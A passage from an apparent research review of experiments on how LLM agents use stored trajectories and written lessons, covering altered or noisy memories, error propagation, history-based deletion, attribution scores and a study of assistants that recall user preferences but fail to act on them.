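The first experiment kept the tasks and the retrieved records the same but replaced the path in each record with the correct one for that past scene. This didn't make the new scenes any more similar to the old ones, so task similarity doesn't explain the results. The corrected records gave an immediate advantage under every storage policy, and the advantage grew during the run with the automatic filter and with no filter. The agent's success must therefore have depended on the content of the stored outputs, not just on having an example in the right format.

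With corrected outputs, the automatic filter and the store-everything policy also performed about equally well, although storing everything made the memory nearly twice as large. This suggests that the filter had helped mainly by keeping out bad paths.

With the strict filter, uncorrected records started out worse than corrected ones, gradually caught up, and had overtaken them after roughly 2,000 tasks. Ida suggests this happened because the reference path is a human driver's and may not be the best one. In RegAgent, the correct answer is exact, so nothing can improve on it. But the driving agent is scored on its distance from the human path, so it gains nothing by driving better than the human did. The agent's own successful paths may instead be more typical or simpler, and so carry over better to a neighbouring scene.

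The second experiment added random noise to the paths in the fixed memory and ran the first 500 scenes. Performance dropped quickly. The noise had a variance of 5. If it shifted each coordinate separately, it moved a point by about 2.8 on average, which is more than the success limit of 2.5, so an agent that reproduced a noisy path exactly would usually fail even in an identical scene. A sufficiently critical agent would have noticed that the example was implausible and planned its own path.

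Both experiments measure success but don't directly measure how closely the agent's output resembles the altered record. An agent might copy a correct path point by point, or it might use the example to work out its speed and adjust the rest, and either would count as uptake. The driving agent is also a favourable case for finding uptake, because it sees a single record and outputs a short list of coordinates that it could copy with little change.

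### How an error travels through three tasks

In error propagation, a mistake in a stored record carries over into a later task and then back into memory. The noise experiment covers only the first step, because the agent could not add to its memory.

Suppose that in RegAgent's task the hidden rule is *y* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, the agent retrieves one record instead of six, and the filter is the loosest one, which accepts errors of up to 1.6.

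1. The first input is (3, 1), and the correct answer is 7. The agent answers 8.5. This counts as a failure, but the error is only 1.5, so the filter lets the run into memory.
2. The second input is (3, 2), and the correct answer is 8. The agent retrieves the first record and reasons, correctly, that raising *x*₂ by 1 adds 1 to the answer. It answers 9.5, again 1.5 too high, and the filter accepts the run.
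3. The third input is (4, 2), and the correct answer is 10. The agent retrieves the second record, correctly adds 2, and makes a slip of 0.3. It answers 11.8.

The agent made no new mistake on the second task, and on the third it never saw the record that the error came from. The loosest filter finally rejects the third answer, whose error is 1.8, while a store-everything policy would keep it for a fourth task. The strict filter would have stopped the chain at the first step. It admits errors of up to 1, so small mistakes can still spread, but it checks each answer against the truth.

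How far a mistake spreads depends on how much of it the agent carries over. In a simple model, let *eₙ* be the error in the *n*th answer, *a* the share of the previous error that the agent inherits, and *uₙ* any new error:

$$e_n = a\,e_{n-1} + u_n$$

If *a* = 1, as in the example, an old mistake persists at full size. If *a* = 0.5, only an eighth of it remains after three more tasks. Errors grow if new ones are in the same direction, or if *a* is greater than 1. Xiong and colleagues write that agents replicate errors and even amplify them, but *a* can't be determined from the success curves.

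The widening gap between ordinary and corrected records also doesn't settle whether errors multiply. As the memory grows, retrieved records come from more similar scenes, so a correct path becomes more useful and a wrong one perhaps more likely to be copied. The gap could widen for that reason even if the share of bad records stayed constant. The trend in the agents' own scores is better evidence. When they stored everything, success stayed flat or fell over the run, even though they had more and closer examples.

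*Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) describes agents that mistake wrong but self-consistent trajectories for successes and reuse them. A model that judges its own work is poorly suited to preventing this. The paper proposes having several different agents attempt the task, a separate agent extract the experience, and the group approve it before it enters memory.

### Misaligned experience replay

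Some records fail to help even though they passed the filter, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. In the preprint, a record is misaligned when its input is similar to the new task's but the agent's output differs from the record's. The agent gets little from the example and has to rely on its own reasoning. In the preprint's abstract, they attribute the problem to outdated or irrelevant records. In the revised abstract, they instead describe executions that seem correct but have limited or even misleading value as examples.

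The two descriptions have different implications for whether agents follow their memory. Suppose the medical agent has stored correct code for finding a patient's first admission, and a user asks about the last admission. If the agent writes suitable new code, output similarity is lower and the preprint's description could fit, although nothing has gone wrong. If it copies the old code, output similarity is high and the answer is wrong. Only the revised description covers this failure, in which the agent follows its memory too closely.

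The test in Xiong and colleagues' preprint gave little support to the idea that old records become outdated. They sorted the medical and driving tasks into three clusters and ran one cluster at a time, so the kind of task changed abruptly twice. Scores generally stayed close to those from the unsorted run.

Ida objects that the study can't separate failures of retrieval from failures of the record or of the model that reads it. A better search might have left the first-admission code out of the prompt, and then the record would not need fixing.

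### Deleting records by their past usefulness

To remove unhelpful records, Xiong and colleagues look at how later tasks turned out. Their history-based rule deletes record *i* if

$$f_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta$$

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, and the sum runs over the tasks for which it retrieved the record. Φ is the evaluator's score for the agent's output *e* on each task *q*. The minimum *n* prevents the deletion of records with too short a history to judge, and β is the lowest acceptable average score. For the medical agent with the strict evaluator, *n* was 5 and β was 0.7. A record retrieved for six questions, four of which the agent answered correctly, would have an average of 0.67 and be deleted.

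That standard is demanding for an agent that answers fewer than four in ten questions correctly. It also penalizes records that are retrieved for hard tasks. A record that raised the success rate on a group of very hard questions from 10% to 40% would be removed, while one that made no difference to easy questions would be kept. And because the medical agent retrieves four records at a time, each answer counts for or against all four.

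A second rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently, and a third combines the first two. The preprint's formula for the combined rule deletes a record only if it fails both tests, but the memory sizes fit Ida's description, in which failing either test is enough. The revised success rates with the strict evaluator, in percent, are below. The medical agent's starting figure differs slightly from the one in the earlier table.

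| Deletion rule | Medical | Driving | Network | RegAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.67 | 51.00 | 85.40 | 70.95 |
| Rarely retrieved | 38.59 | 50.94 | 80.80 | 67.65 |
| Low past usefulness | 42.06 | 51.81 | 89.60 | 69.80 |
| Combined | 42.34 | 49.97 | 85.50 | 66.58 |

Deleting by past usefulness raised the medical and network scores by three to four points. The gain in driving was small enough to be due to chance, and RegAgent did slightly worse. The combined rule saved the most space. In the preprint, it cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248 and still improved the score.

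Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of misaligned records. As evidence, they show that deleted records had much lower output similarity than surviving ones at comparable input similarity. For the driving agent, this finding may be circular. The rule deletes a record when the plans made with it end up far from the correct paths. If output similarity also measures distance from the correct path, deleted records will score low because of how they were selected. The medical agent's result doesn't have this flaw, because the plagiarism detector compares two programs without reference to the right answer.

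In the revised abstract, Xiong and colleagues call the results of later tasks "free quality labels" for stored records. This holds only if something already checks those results reliably. When the preprint's experiments used the automatic evaluator both to admit records and to delete them based on usefulness, the medical score rose from 31.35% to 32.04%, but the driving score fell from 37.04% to 34.02% and the network score from 60.67% to 53.08%. An evaluator that rates bad runs as good will keep the records that led to them and may delete useful ones.

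The size of the network agent's memory may help explain how this happens. The memory ended up with 1,115 records with deletion and 1,083 without it. Since deletion can only remove records, the evaluator must have accepted more of the agent's answers in the run with deletion, although fewer of them were correct. The difference is small and comes from a single comparison, but it fits with the memory gradually filling with answers of the kind the evaluator tended to accept.

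### Models and kinds of memory

Xiong and colleagues repeated parts of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends. All three models date from 2024, so the results don't show whether newer models, which may be better at spotting a bad example, follow their records as closely.

The results also apply only to complete past runs, which are easier to imitate than written lessons. In experiments that altered both, changing the lessons generally affected the agents' behavior less.

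## Experiments that alter or scramble the stored text

Deleting a memory from the prompt also removes its heading and makes the prompt shorter. To isolate the effect of the words, Zhao and colleagues left the memory in the prompt and altered its text. They did this with trajectories and lessons in four memory systems (ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory). They concluded that agents depend on trajectories but often disregard or misinterpret lessons, even when lessons are the only experience they have.

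Their evidence is fairly strong for trajectories but weaker for lessons than the conclusion suggests, partly because they damaged the lessons only mildly and looked mainly at success rates.

### How the experimenters altered the text

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the alterations with an ExpeL prompt in which the agent must find out how a Russian grand duke's wife died. The memory holds a past run on the question of which of two men died first, along with some advice on searching.

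| Stored text | Alteration | What the prompt then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Empty | The heading "Here are some examples:" with nothing under it |
| Trajectories | Shuffle | The same steps in random order, so that "Answer is CORRECT" comes before the first search |
| Trajectories | Irrelevant | A run for an unrelated question, about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father |
| Lessons | Empty | The heading that introduces the lessons, with nothing under it |
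| Lessons | Corrupt | The same advice with a few words replaced by tags such as CORRUPTED_561 |
| Lessons | Irrelevant | "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." |
| Lessons | Filler | Strings of hash signs, asterisks and other symbols |

The experiment has no shuffled version of the lessons because the order of a list of tips carries little meaning. A separate condition deletes the whole section, including the heading, so it works like the on/off comparisons in other studies.

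The Corrupt example changes the text surprisingly little. One of its tips has lost only a couple of minor words and still includes both the advice to look up the exact name and the reason, which is to avoid confusing people with similar names. An agent that read and followed this tip would behave almost as it did before. In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe harsher changes, such as reversing cause and effect or swapping verbs, but the example contains none of these. If it is typical, an unchanged success rate under Corrupt could mean either that the agent ignores its lessons or that it still understands them despite the changes.

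The Filler and Irrelevant conditions remove the advice without putting bad advice in its place. The agent can't act on Filler's row of asterisks, and Irrelevant's remark about art gives it no reason to search differently.

The altered trajectories are more likely to do active harm. In the Irrelevant example, the question is about a birthplace, but the steps are lookups of two mathematicians and the final answer is "yes". An agent that imitated this run would do worse than one with no example. ExpeL uses retrieved runs as its worked demonstrations, up to six for a HotpotQA question and two for an ALFWorld or WebShop task. Emptying the trajectories therefore removes examples of how to write an action, as well as whatever the agent could learn about the task from the runs.

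Trajectories take up more of the prompt than lessons do and also demonstrate the format, so a larger drop in performance after altering trajectories is not quite comparable to a smaller drop after altering lessons.

### Agents with both trajectories and lessons

Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL on HotpotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop with GPT-4o as the backbone model. On most of these tasks, success fell substantially when they removed the trajectories, emptied them or replaced them with irrelevant ones. Altering the lessons usually changed success little, and removing them entirely made only a marginal difference. Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than most of the other models they tested, showed the same pattern.

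The results were similar for DC-RS, the variant of Dynamic Cheatsheet that keeps past questions and answers alongside its notes. The exceptions were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a set of physics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. On both, success was about equally sensitive to the two kinds of text.

G-Memory, the shared memory for teams of agents, allows a finer comparison because it stores both reference trajectories, which come from a curated collection, and execution trajectories, which come from the agents' own work. The table shows ALFWorld results with Qwen3-235B, with task counts calculated from the percentages.

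| Alteration | Success (%) | Tasks solved, of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 105 |
| Reference trajectories replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 | 64 |
| Execution trajectories emptied | 71.6 | 96 |
| Lessons replaced with filler | 77.6 | 104 |

The loss of 41 tasks in the second row is far too large to be chance, so the agents' success depended on the content of the reference section. The other two rows are less decisive. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on either difference would be about 10 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents use both kinds of trajectory faithfully, but the figure here for the agents' own runs is a difference of nine tasks. With filler in place of the lessons, the agents solved one task fewer, so the best estimate of the lessons' net contribution is close to zero, although the data are also compatible with a real benefit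 of several points.

In the three systems whose memories grow during the test, the effect of an alteration may also build up from task to task. ExpeL's results are easier to interpret because its memory stays fixed.

### Larger and newer models

To test whether only small models fail to apply abstract advice, Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The larger models succeeded more often. At every size, though, altering the trajectories sharply reduced success, while corrupting the lessons or replacing them with filler or irrelevant remarks changed little.

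Zhao and colleagues tested 10 backbone models in their February 2026 preprint and 13 in the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference. They report that the gap between trajectories and lessons persists across model sizes. The models include Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2025, so the finding is harder to dismiss as specific to GPT-4o and its contemporaries. However, they did not run every model with every memory system.

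The difference between the two kinds of text looked larger with Qwen3-235B than with GPT-4o-mini. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more selective about what they use, but two models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend.

### Questions on which no alteration mattered

On some tasks, the trajectories made no clear difference either. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, which require the agent to combine several facts. The table gives the number of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

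| Alteration | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Trajectories: shuffle | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons: corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
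| Lessons: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Zhao and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the models could answer from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but the table has no row for an agent without memory, so it doesn't show that ExpeL's memory improved the scores. If the memory didn't help, altering it could not have removed any benefit.

The table also shows how much scores can change for reasons unrelated to the lessons. On Musique, Qwen3-14B answered 34 questions correctly with a bare heading and 44 with a heading followed by symbols, though neither prompt contained any lessons. A gap of three or four questions is therefore weak evidence that lessons had an effect.

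The comparisons within a column also share a single unaltered run, so they are not independent evidence about whether the memory helps. With Qwen3-32B, all seven alterations scored higher than the unaltered run on 2Wiki and lower on Musique. One slightly lucky unaltered run would explain all seven small declines on Musique, and one slightly unlucky run would explain the gains on 2Wiki. The same caution applies when several alterations of a lesson all appear harmless.

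### ReasoningBank without its lessons, and with symbols in their place

In the systems that store both trajectories and lessons, the trajectories might influence the agent more than the lessons do. ReasoningBank rules this out by giving the agent no trajectories, only the three lessons most similar to the current task. Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four WebArena sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a map.

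Deleting the lessons lowered success on all four sites. Corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols barely lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were similarly insensitive to what the lessons contained.

The benefit of a lesson memory can be split into two parts. If *S* is the success rate under each condition, then

$$S_{\text{lessons}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{lessons}} - S_{\text{filler}}) + (S_{\text{filler}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

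The first bracket on the right measures how much words help compared with a block of symbols, and the second measures how much the symbols help compared with an empty space. On a straightforward reading of Zhao and colleagues' results, nearly all of the benefit is in the second bracket.

It is odd that symbols help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or style of a text block may be enough, and the heading does remain when symbols replace the lessons. They don't test this, but an experimenter could do so by rewording the heading, or by putting a block of symbols in the prompt with no mention of experience.

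A less surprising possibility is that the words do help, but the samples are too small to show it reliably. The sites have between 106 and 187 tasks each. If success is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two runs is 10 to 14 points per site, and nearly 6 points for all 584 tasks together. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBank, reported that it beat an agent without memory by 8.3% on WebArena with the same model, apparently in percentage points. If the words accounted for half of that advantage, the filler comparison would not reliably detect it.

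The evidence that deletion hurts is also limited, because four declines on four sites would happen by chance one time in sixteen if a rise and a fall were equally likely. But Ouyang and colleagues' own comparison makes a real benefit more believable.

Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs or confidence intervals. They also describe the ReasoningBank agent as using both a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output vary from run to run, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. These settings are incompatible, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the experiment unchanged.

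Despite these limitations, the experiment should have detected a large benefit from the lessons' content if that benefit was present on every site and with every model. It is good evidence against a benefit of 20 points, but poor evidence against one of four points.

### Wrong labels in worked examples

Researchers met a similar puzzle before agents had lesson memories. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, studied prompts that contain a few worked examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new case for the model to label. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples still helped because they showed the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and how to format an answer.

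Random labels are a weak test of whether models learn anything from the pairing of a review with its label. With two possible labels, a random one is correct half of the time, and the wrong ones don't follow any alternative rule. A model that can already recognize a positive review therefore has little basis for changing its answer.

Later results were more mixed. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the effect of correct labels varied a good deal with the task and set-up, and could be substantial. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that the examples consistently showed the opposite rule. Small models largely kept to what they had learned in training, while large ones followed the reversed examples and so got the answers wrong.

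If the same holds for stored lessons, replacing them with symbols or remarks about art is a poor way to test whether an agent reads them. An agent that loses good advice can fall back on what it already knows and may do about as well. An experimenter should instead give it lessons that are clear and plausible but wrong.

### Correct and incorrect skills on AppWorld

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested an agent on 30 AppWorld tasks using matched correct and incorrect skills. The agent succeeded on 40% of the tasks with correct skills, 20% with incorrect ones and 23% with none.

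The agent succeeded twice as often with correct skills as with incorrect ones, which suggests that it did use them. This result points the opposite way from Zhao and colleagues' findings, but it rests on very few tasks. With one run per task, the percentages correspond to 12, 6 and 7 successes. Wang and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, but treating the runs as independent gives a 95% margin of about 23 points on the 20-point difference between correct and incorrect skills, so the difference could be due to chance.

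Both conditions used the same 30 tasks, so comparing the results task by task might settle the matter. Suppose the agent solved six tasks with incorrect skills, and solved those same six plus six more with correct skills. Luck alone would make all six changes go in the same direction about 3% of the time. But if the two conditions had no solved tasks in common, which the percentages also allow, there would be 12 changes one way and 6 the other, and luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time.

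The agent did almost as well with incorrect skills as with no skills. It may have noticed the errors and set those skills aside, which would mean it read its memory selectively rather than ignoring it. Or parts of the skills may have been useful enough to make up for the errors. The difference was only one task, which is too small to support much theorising.

The two studies could both be right. AppWorld tasks require the agent to write code for simulated apps, and a skill can contain details about those apps that no model could guess. A model is more likely to know already that it can rephrase a search. Zhao and colleagues also removed or blurred good advice, whereas Wang and colleagues compared good advice with bad.

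Wang and colleagues' main experiment also bears on the overshadowing question. They compared agents that retrieved only trajectories with agents that retrieved both trajectories and lessons, averaging the results over three runs with different random seeds. If agents with trajectories ignored lessons, adding lessons should have changed nothing. On ScienceWorld, adding lessons lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 7.2% with Llama-4-Scout and from 43.8% to 36.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, but raised it from 51.7% to 56.3% with Gemma-4-31B. The lessons therefore seem to have had an effect, which was harmful with two of the models. However, if both kinds of text had to fit within the same retrieval limit, lessons could have caused some of the harm by displacing useful trajectories, even if the agent never acted on a lesson.

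### When a lesson rescues some tasks and breaks others

Even a perfectly measured success rate can hide what a lesson does. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks twice, once with a real lesson in its prompt and once with symbols in place of the lesson.

| | Succeeds with symbols | Fails with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the lesson | 40 | 10 |
| Fails with the lesson | 10 | 40 |

The agent's success rate was 50% whether or not it saw the lesson, but the lesson led it to complete ten tasks it would otherwise have failed and to fail ten it would otherwise have completed. Perhaps the lesson was to open the most recent order first, which is right for some customers and wrong for others. An agent that followed this advice every time could easily have the same success rate as one that never saw it.

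With *r* tasks rescued and *b* tasks broken out of *n*, the two quantities are

$$\text{net change} = \frac{r-b}{n}, \qquad \text{turnover} = \frac{r+b}{n}$$

Here the net change is 0 and the turnover is 20%. A comparison of success rates measures only the net change. So does McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired successes and failures, which tests whether the numbers of rescues and breakages differ. More data wouldn't help. With 1,000 rescues and 1,000 breakages in 10,000 tasks, the experimenter would know precisely that the net change was near zero, but would still be wrong to say that the agent had ignored the lesson.

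Turnover needs its own baseline because some tasks change from success to failure whenever anything in the prompt changes. On Musique, the bare heading and the symbols differed by ten questions, so at least ten outcomes changed even though neither prompt contained advice. A reasonable control is to reword the lesson without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the outcome of 6 tasks and replacing the lesson with symbols changes 20, the additional 14 are evidence that the meaning had an effect. If both change about 20, turnover is not evidence of uptake.

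Lessons apparently do cause some failures in ReasoningBank. To explain why altered lessons sometimes led to better results than real ones, Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. In one, the agent had to list chargers made by Anker. With lessons in its prompt, it typed the brand into the search box without pressing Enter, saw a page of unrelated products and reported that there were no Anker chargers, citing a lesson about what to do when search results are missing. Without lessons, it pressed Enter and found the chargers. Its failure to press Enter may have been chance, but it doesn't seem to have ignored the lesson, since it gave the lesson as its reason for giving up.

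Another of these cases is less convincing. The user asks about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. Zhao and colleagues count the run without lessons as a success, although it reports on order 170, which another of their examples dates to May 2023. The run with lessons at least picked an order from 2022, but they count it as a failure. The scoring of at least one of the two "broken" tasks is therefore doubtful, and the size of the turnover depends on such scoring.

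Cancellation is unlikely to explain all of Zhao and colleagues' results, because rescues and breakages would have to balance across several tests, models and alterations, and there is no particular reason why they should. A rough balance is more plausible than an exact one, though, and given the margins of error, it would be enough to produce these results. Publishing the outcome of each task under each condition would let others check whether this happened.

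### Looking at actions

Zhao and colleagues define experience faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but their alteration experiments mostly report whether the agent succeeded. They also estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influences the model's output, which is a different kind of evidence. As with the AGENTS.md files, success rates can miss a change in behaviour. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, the agent took almost three fewer steps per task with ReasoningBank than with no memory.

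A drop in success after the stored text is altered shows that the altered text affected the agent, but not that the agent had relied on the original. For example, a trajectory that opens with "Answer is CORRECT" and then starts searching might confuse an agent that would have done well with no trajectory.

A more direct test would change one detail of a lesson and check whether the agent's action changes to match. The mug task from Reflexion suits this test because its reflection names the desk with the lamp. An experimenter could give the agent a true note that names desk 1 in one run and a false note that names desk 2 in another, and record which desk it goes to first. Suppose that over 50 rooms, the agent starts at desk 1 in 45 rooms with the true note and at desk 2 in 40 rooms with the false one. This would show that the note influences its first move, even if the agent eventually finds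 the lamp in every room and its success rate never changes.

Altering the stored text works as a test when the lesson recommends something specific. Advice to "verify before answering" is much harder to test, because no single action distinguishes an agent that followed the advice from one that would have checked anyway.

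## Studies of where a stored lesson gets lost

Zhao and colleagues propose three reasons why an agent might do about as well with symbols in its prompt as with lessons: the lessons are too vague or fit the task badly, the backbone model relies more on the current trajectory than on retrieved text, or the model can do the task unaided. The fix depends on the cause. Better writing would improve a vague lesson, but it wouldn't help if the model gives lessons little weight, and a model that can already do the task may not need a lesson.

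### Lessons that lead agents astray

To examine the quality of the lessons, Zhao and colleagues collected WebArena tasks that the ReasoningBank agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted these failures into three kinds:

- Distraction: the agent pursues a goal that the lesson suggests instead of the user's.
- Overreliance: the agent assumes that a page has the layout or workflow described in the lesson, and doesn't check.
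- Premature inference: the agent concludes from past patterns that an item must exist or an action must have worked, and stops too early.

The table gives each kind's share of the failures, in percent.

| Model and site | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shop | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, administration pages | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
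| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forum | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, map | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, administration pages | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, forum | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, map | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |

All three kinds describe lessons that the agent acted on wrongly rather than ignored. The agent that gave up on finding Anker chargers cited a lesson as its reason. In the refund example, the agent left an order's details closed, citing a memory item that advised against opening them if the total was already visible. That advice named a specific situation and action, but the agent applied it to a question that may have needed the details.

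The example of premature inference is less convincing. A user asks for the most recent order that is still being processed. The agent reports a cancelled order when it has lessons but finds a pending one when it doesn't. No lesson appears in the reasoning that Zhao and colleagues print for the failed run, so nothing connects the mistake to the memory. Agents without lessons also stray from the task and draw conclusions too early. To find out how many of these errors the lessons caused, someone would have to sort the failures of agents without lessons into the same categories, ideally without knowing which runs had lessons.

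Zhao and colleagues give no counts, but Gemini's percentages require at least 31 cases for the shop, 22 for the administration pages, 15 for the forum and 16 for the map. If each case is a separate task, at least 84 of the 584 tasks succeeded without lessons and failed with them. Deleting the lessons lowered Gemini's overall success on all four sites, so if these are the same runs, even more tasks must have failed without lessons and succeeded with them. At least 29% of the tasks would then have had different outcomes with and without lessons. Some of these differences are surely due to chance variation between runs, and some could come from the heading above the lessons. Still, lessons could change what agents do on many tasks without changing the success rate much.

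Zhao and colleagues also argue that poor lessons are not the only problem. In ExpeL, the backbone model writes the lessons it later uses, so larger models should write better ones, yet agents were about equally insensitive to altered lessons at every model size. However, a larger model may also need the advice less, which could cancel out the benefit of better lessons.

### Which parts of the prompt influence the output

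For evidence of a bias inside the model, Zhao and colleagues turned to an attribution method, which scores how strongly each part of a prompt influences the output. They call it integrated gradients. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers contains several attention heads. A head assigns weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For head *h* in layer *l*, the score is

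$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{T} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(Y \mid X)}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

*A* is the table of attention weights, and the superscript *T* swaps its rows and columns. The loss, 𝓛, is low when the model gives the output *Y* a high probability after reading the prompt *X*. The fraction is the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in an attention weight would change the loss. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A token therefore scores high if the model attends to it and the output is sensitive to that attention.

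To score a whole section *s* of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues add up the scores of its tokens and divide by the number of tokens, |*Tₛ*|:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,l}^{(s)} = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{x_i \in T_s}\,\sum_{y_j \in Y} \mathrm{IG}_{h,l}[i,j]$$

The name is a little misleading. Integrated gradients usually averages the gradient over a series of inputs running from a blank one to the real one, while this formula uses only the gradient at the real prompt.

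Zhao and colleagues applied the method to ExpeL on ALFWorld and divided the prompt into system instructions, lessons, retrieved trajectories and the current trajectory. With Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low in every layer, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Retrieved trajectories had moderate, steady scores. The current trajectory scored highest, especially in the later layers. Smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

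These scores agree with the alteration experiments, but they don't prove that the lessons had little causal effect. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and removing a lesson is a large change. The way Zhao and colleagues computed the scores also has problems. The full calculation required too much computation for long prompts, so they used the size of the gradient at each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. They also scored only the last prompt, just before the agent's final action.

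A lesson may have already influenced the agent's actions before its influence is measured. In the mug task from Reflexion, the note about the lamp's location matters when the agent chooses where to go first. By the time the agent switches the lamp on, the current trajectory already records that it is at desk 1 with a lamp in front of it. At that step, the trajectory would score high and the note low, even if the agent had gone to the desk because of the note.

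Averaging over tokens can also hide a short but decisive phrase. Suppose the lessons section has 200 tokens, and the two tokens in "desk 1" score 1 each while the rest score 0. Its average is 0.01. If the current trajectory has 50 tokens that score 0.05 each, its average is five times higher, although the totals are similar (2 and 2.5).

Another reason for caution is that the section's score rose in the early and middle layers when Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons but kept the heading. The agent then had no lessons to follow, so the score must partly reflect something other than their use.

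Even an accurate low score wouldn't show that the model is biased. At any given step, most of the lessons in ExpeL's full list are irrelevant, so a model would usually be right to choose its next action based mainly on the immediate situation. Evidence of bias would have to come from steps where a lesson should have determined the action but didn't.

### Tasks the model can do unaided

The remaining explanation is based on the test on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, where none of the changes to the memory made a clear difference. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge, but the agent could also search Wikipedia, so it may have looked up what it didn't know. Either way, it had little need for past experience.

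This could explain why a memory has no effect, but not why agents depend more on trajectories than on lessons, since a model that can do the task without help needs neither. The type of question doesn't explain the difference either. On HotpotQA, which has similar questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with an intact memory and between 47 and 56 with altered lessons, while altering the trajectories changed its score much more.

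### Stating a fact and acting on it

A paired test can show more directly where stored information gets lost. The experimenter asks the agent about a stored item, then separately gives it a task where that item should affect its behavior. If the agent answers the question correctly but fails the task, the item was stored and the agent could retrieve it, at least when asked.

The largest test of this kind concerns personal assistants. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, used 1,000 preferences and circumstances of 50 invented users. For a user with a pollen allergy, the test works as follows:

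1. The assistant receives the user's past conversations one piece at a time. In one version, the user states the allergy outright. In another, it comes up in passing, in an email that the user wants polished. In a third, the assistant has to infer it from the user's behaviour.
2. In the Know test, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?"
3. In the Act test, which takes place in a separate session, the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the reply with one from the same model without memory, and the assistant passes if its reply takes better account of the allergy.

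Feng and colleagues define the utilization rate as the share of remembered items that the assistant also acts on:

$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{N_{\text{know and act}}}{N_{\text{know and act}} + N_{\text{know but not act}}}$$

The study tested 16 systems. Some had no separate memory and received the whole history in the prompt, so retrieval could not fail. In this setup, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of the preferences users had stated outright but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those. Averaged over all three versions, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds of what it remembered. This is good evidence that models can fail to use relevant text even when it is in the prompt.

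The scoring makes the exact rates uncertain. Zep, a system that stores facts in a graph, recalled 2.3% of the preferences that came up in passing but passed 10.8% of the matching Act tests, so some passes are luck. The comparison can also be too strict. If the reply without memory recommends allergy tablets, an equally good reply from an assistant that remembered the allergy may not count as better.

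A shorter, cleaner prompt seems to help a model act on what it remembers. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of what it remembered with the full history, and on 54.6% with Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves the relevant ones.

### The 722 cases of knowing without acting

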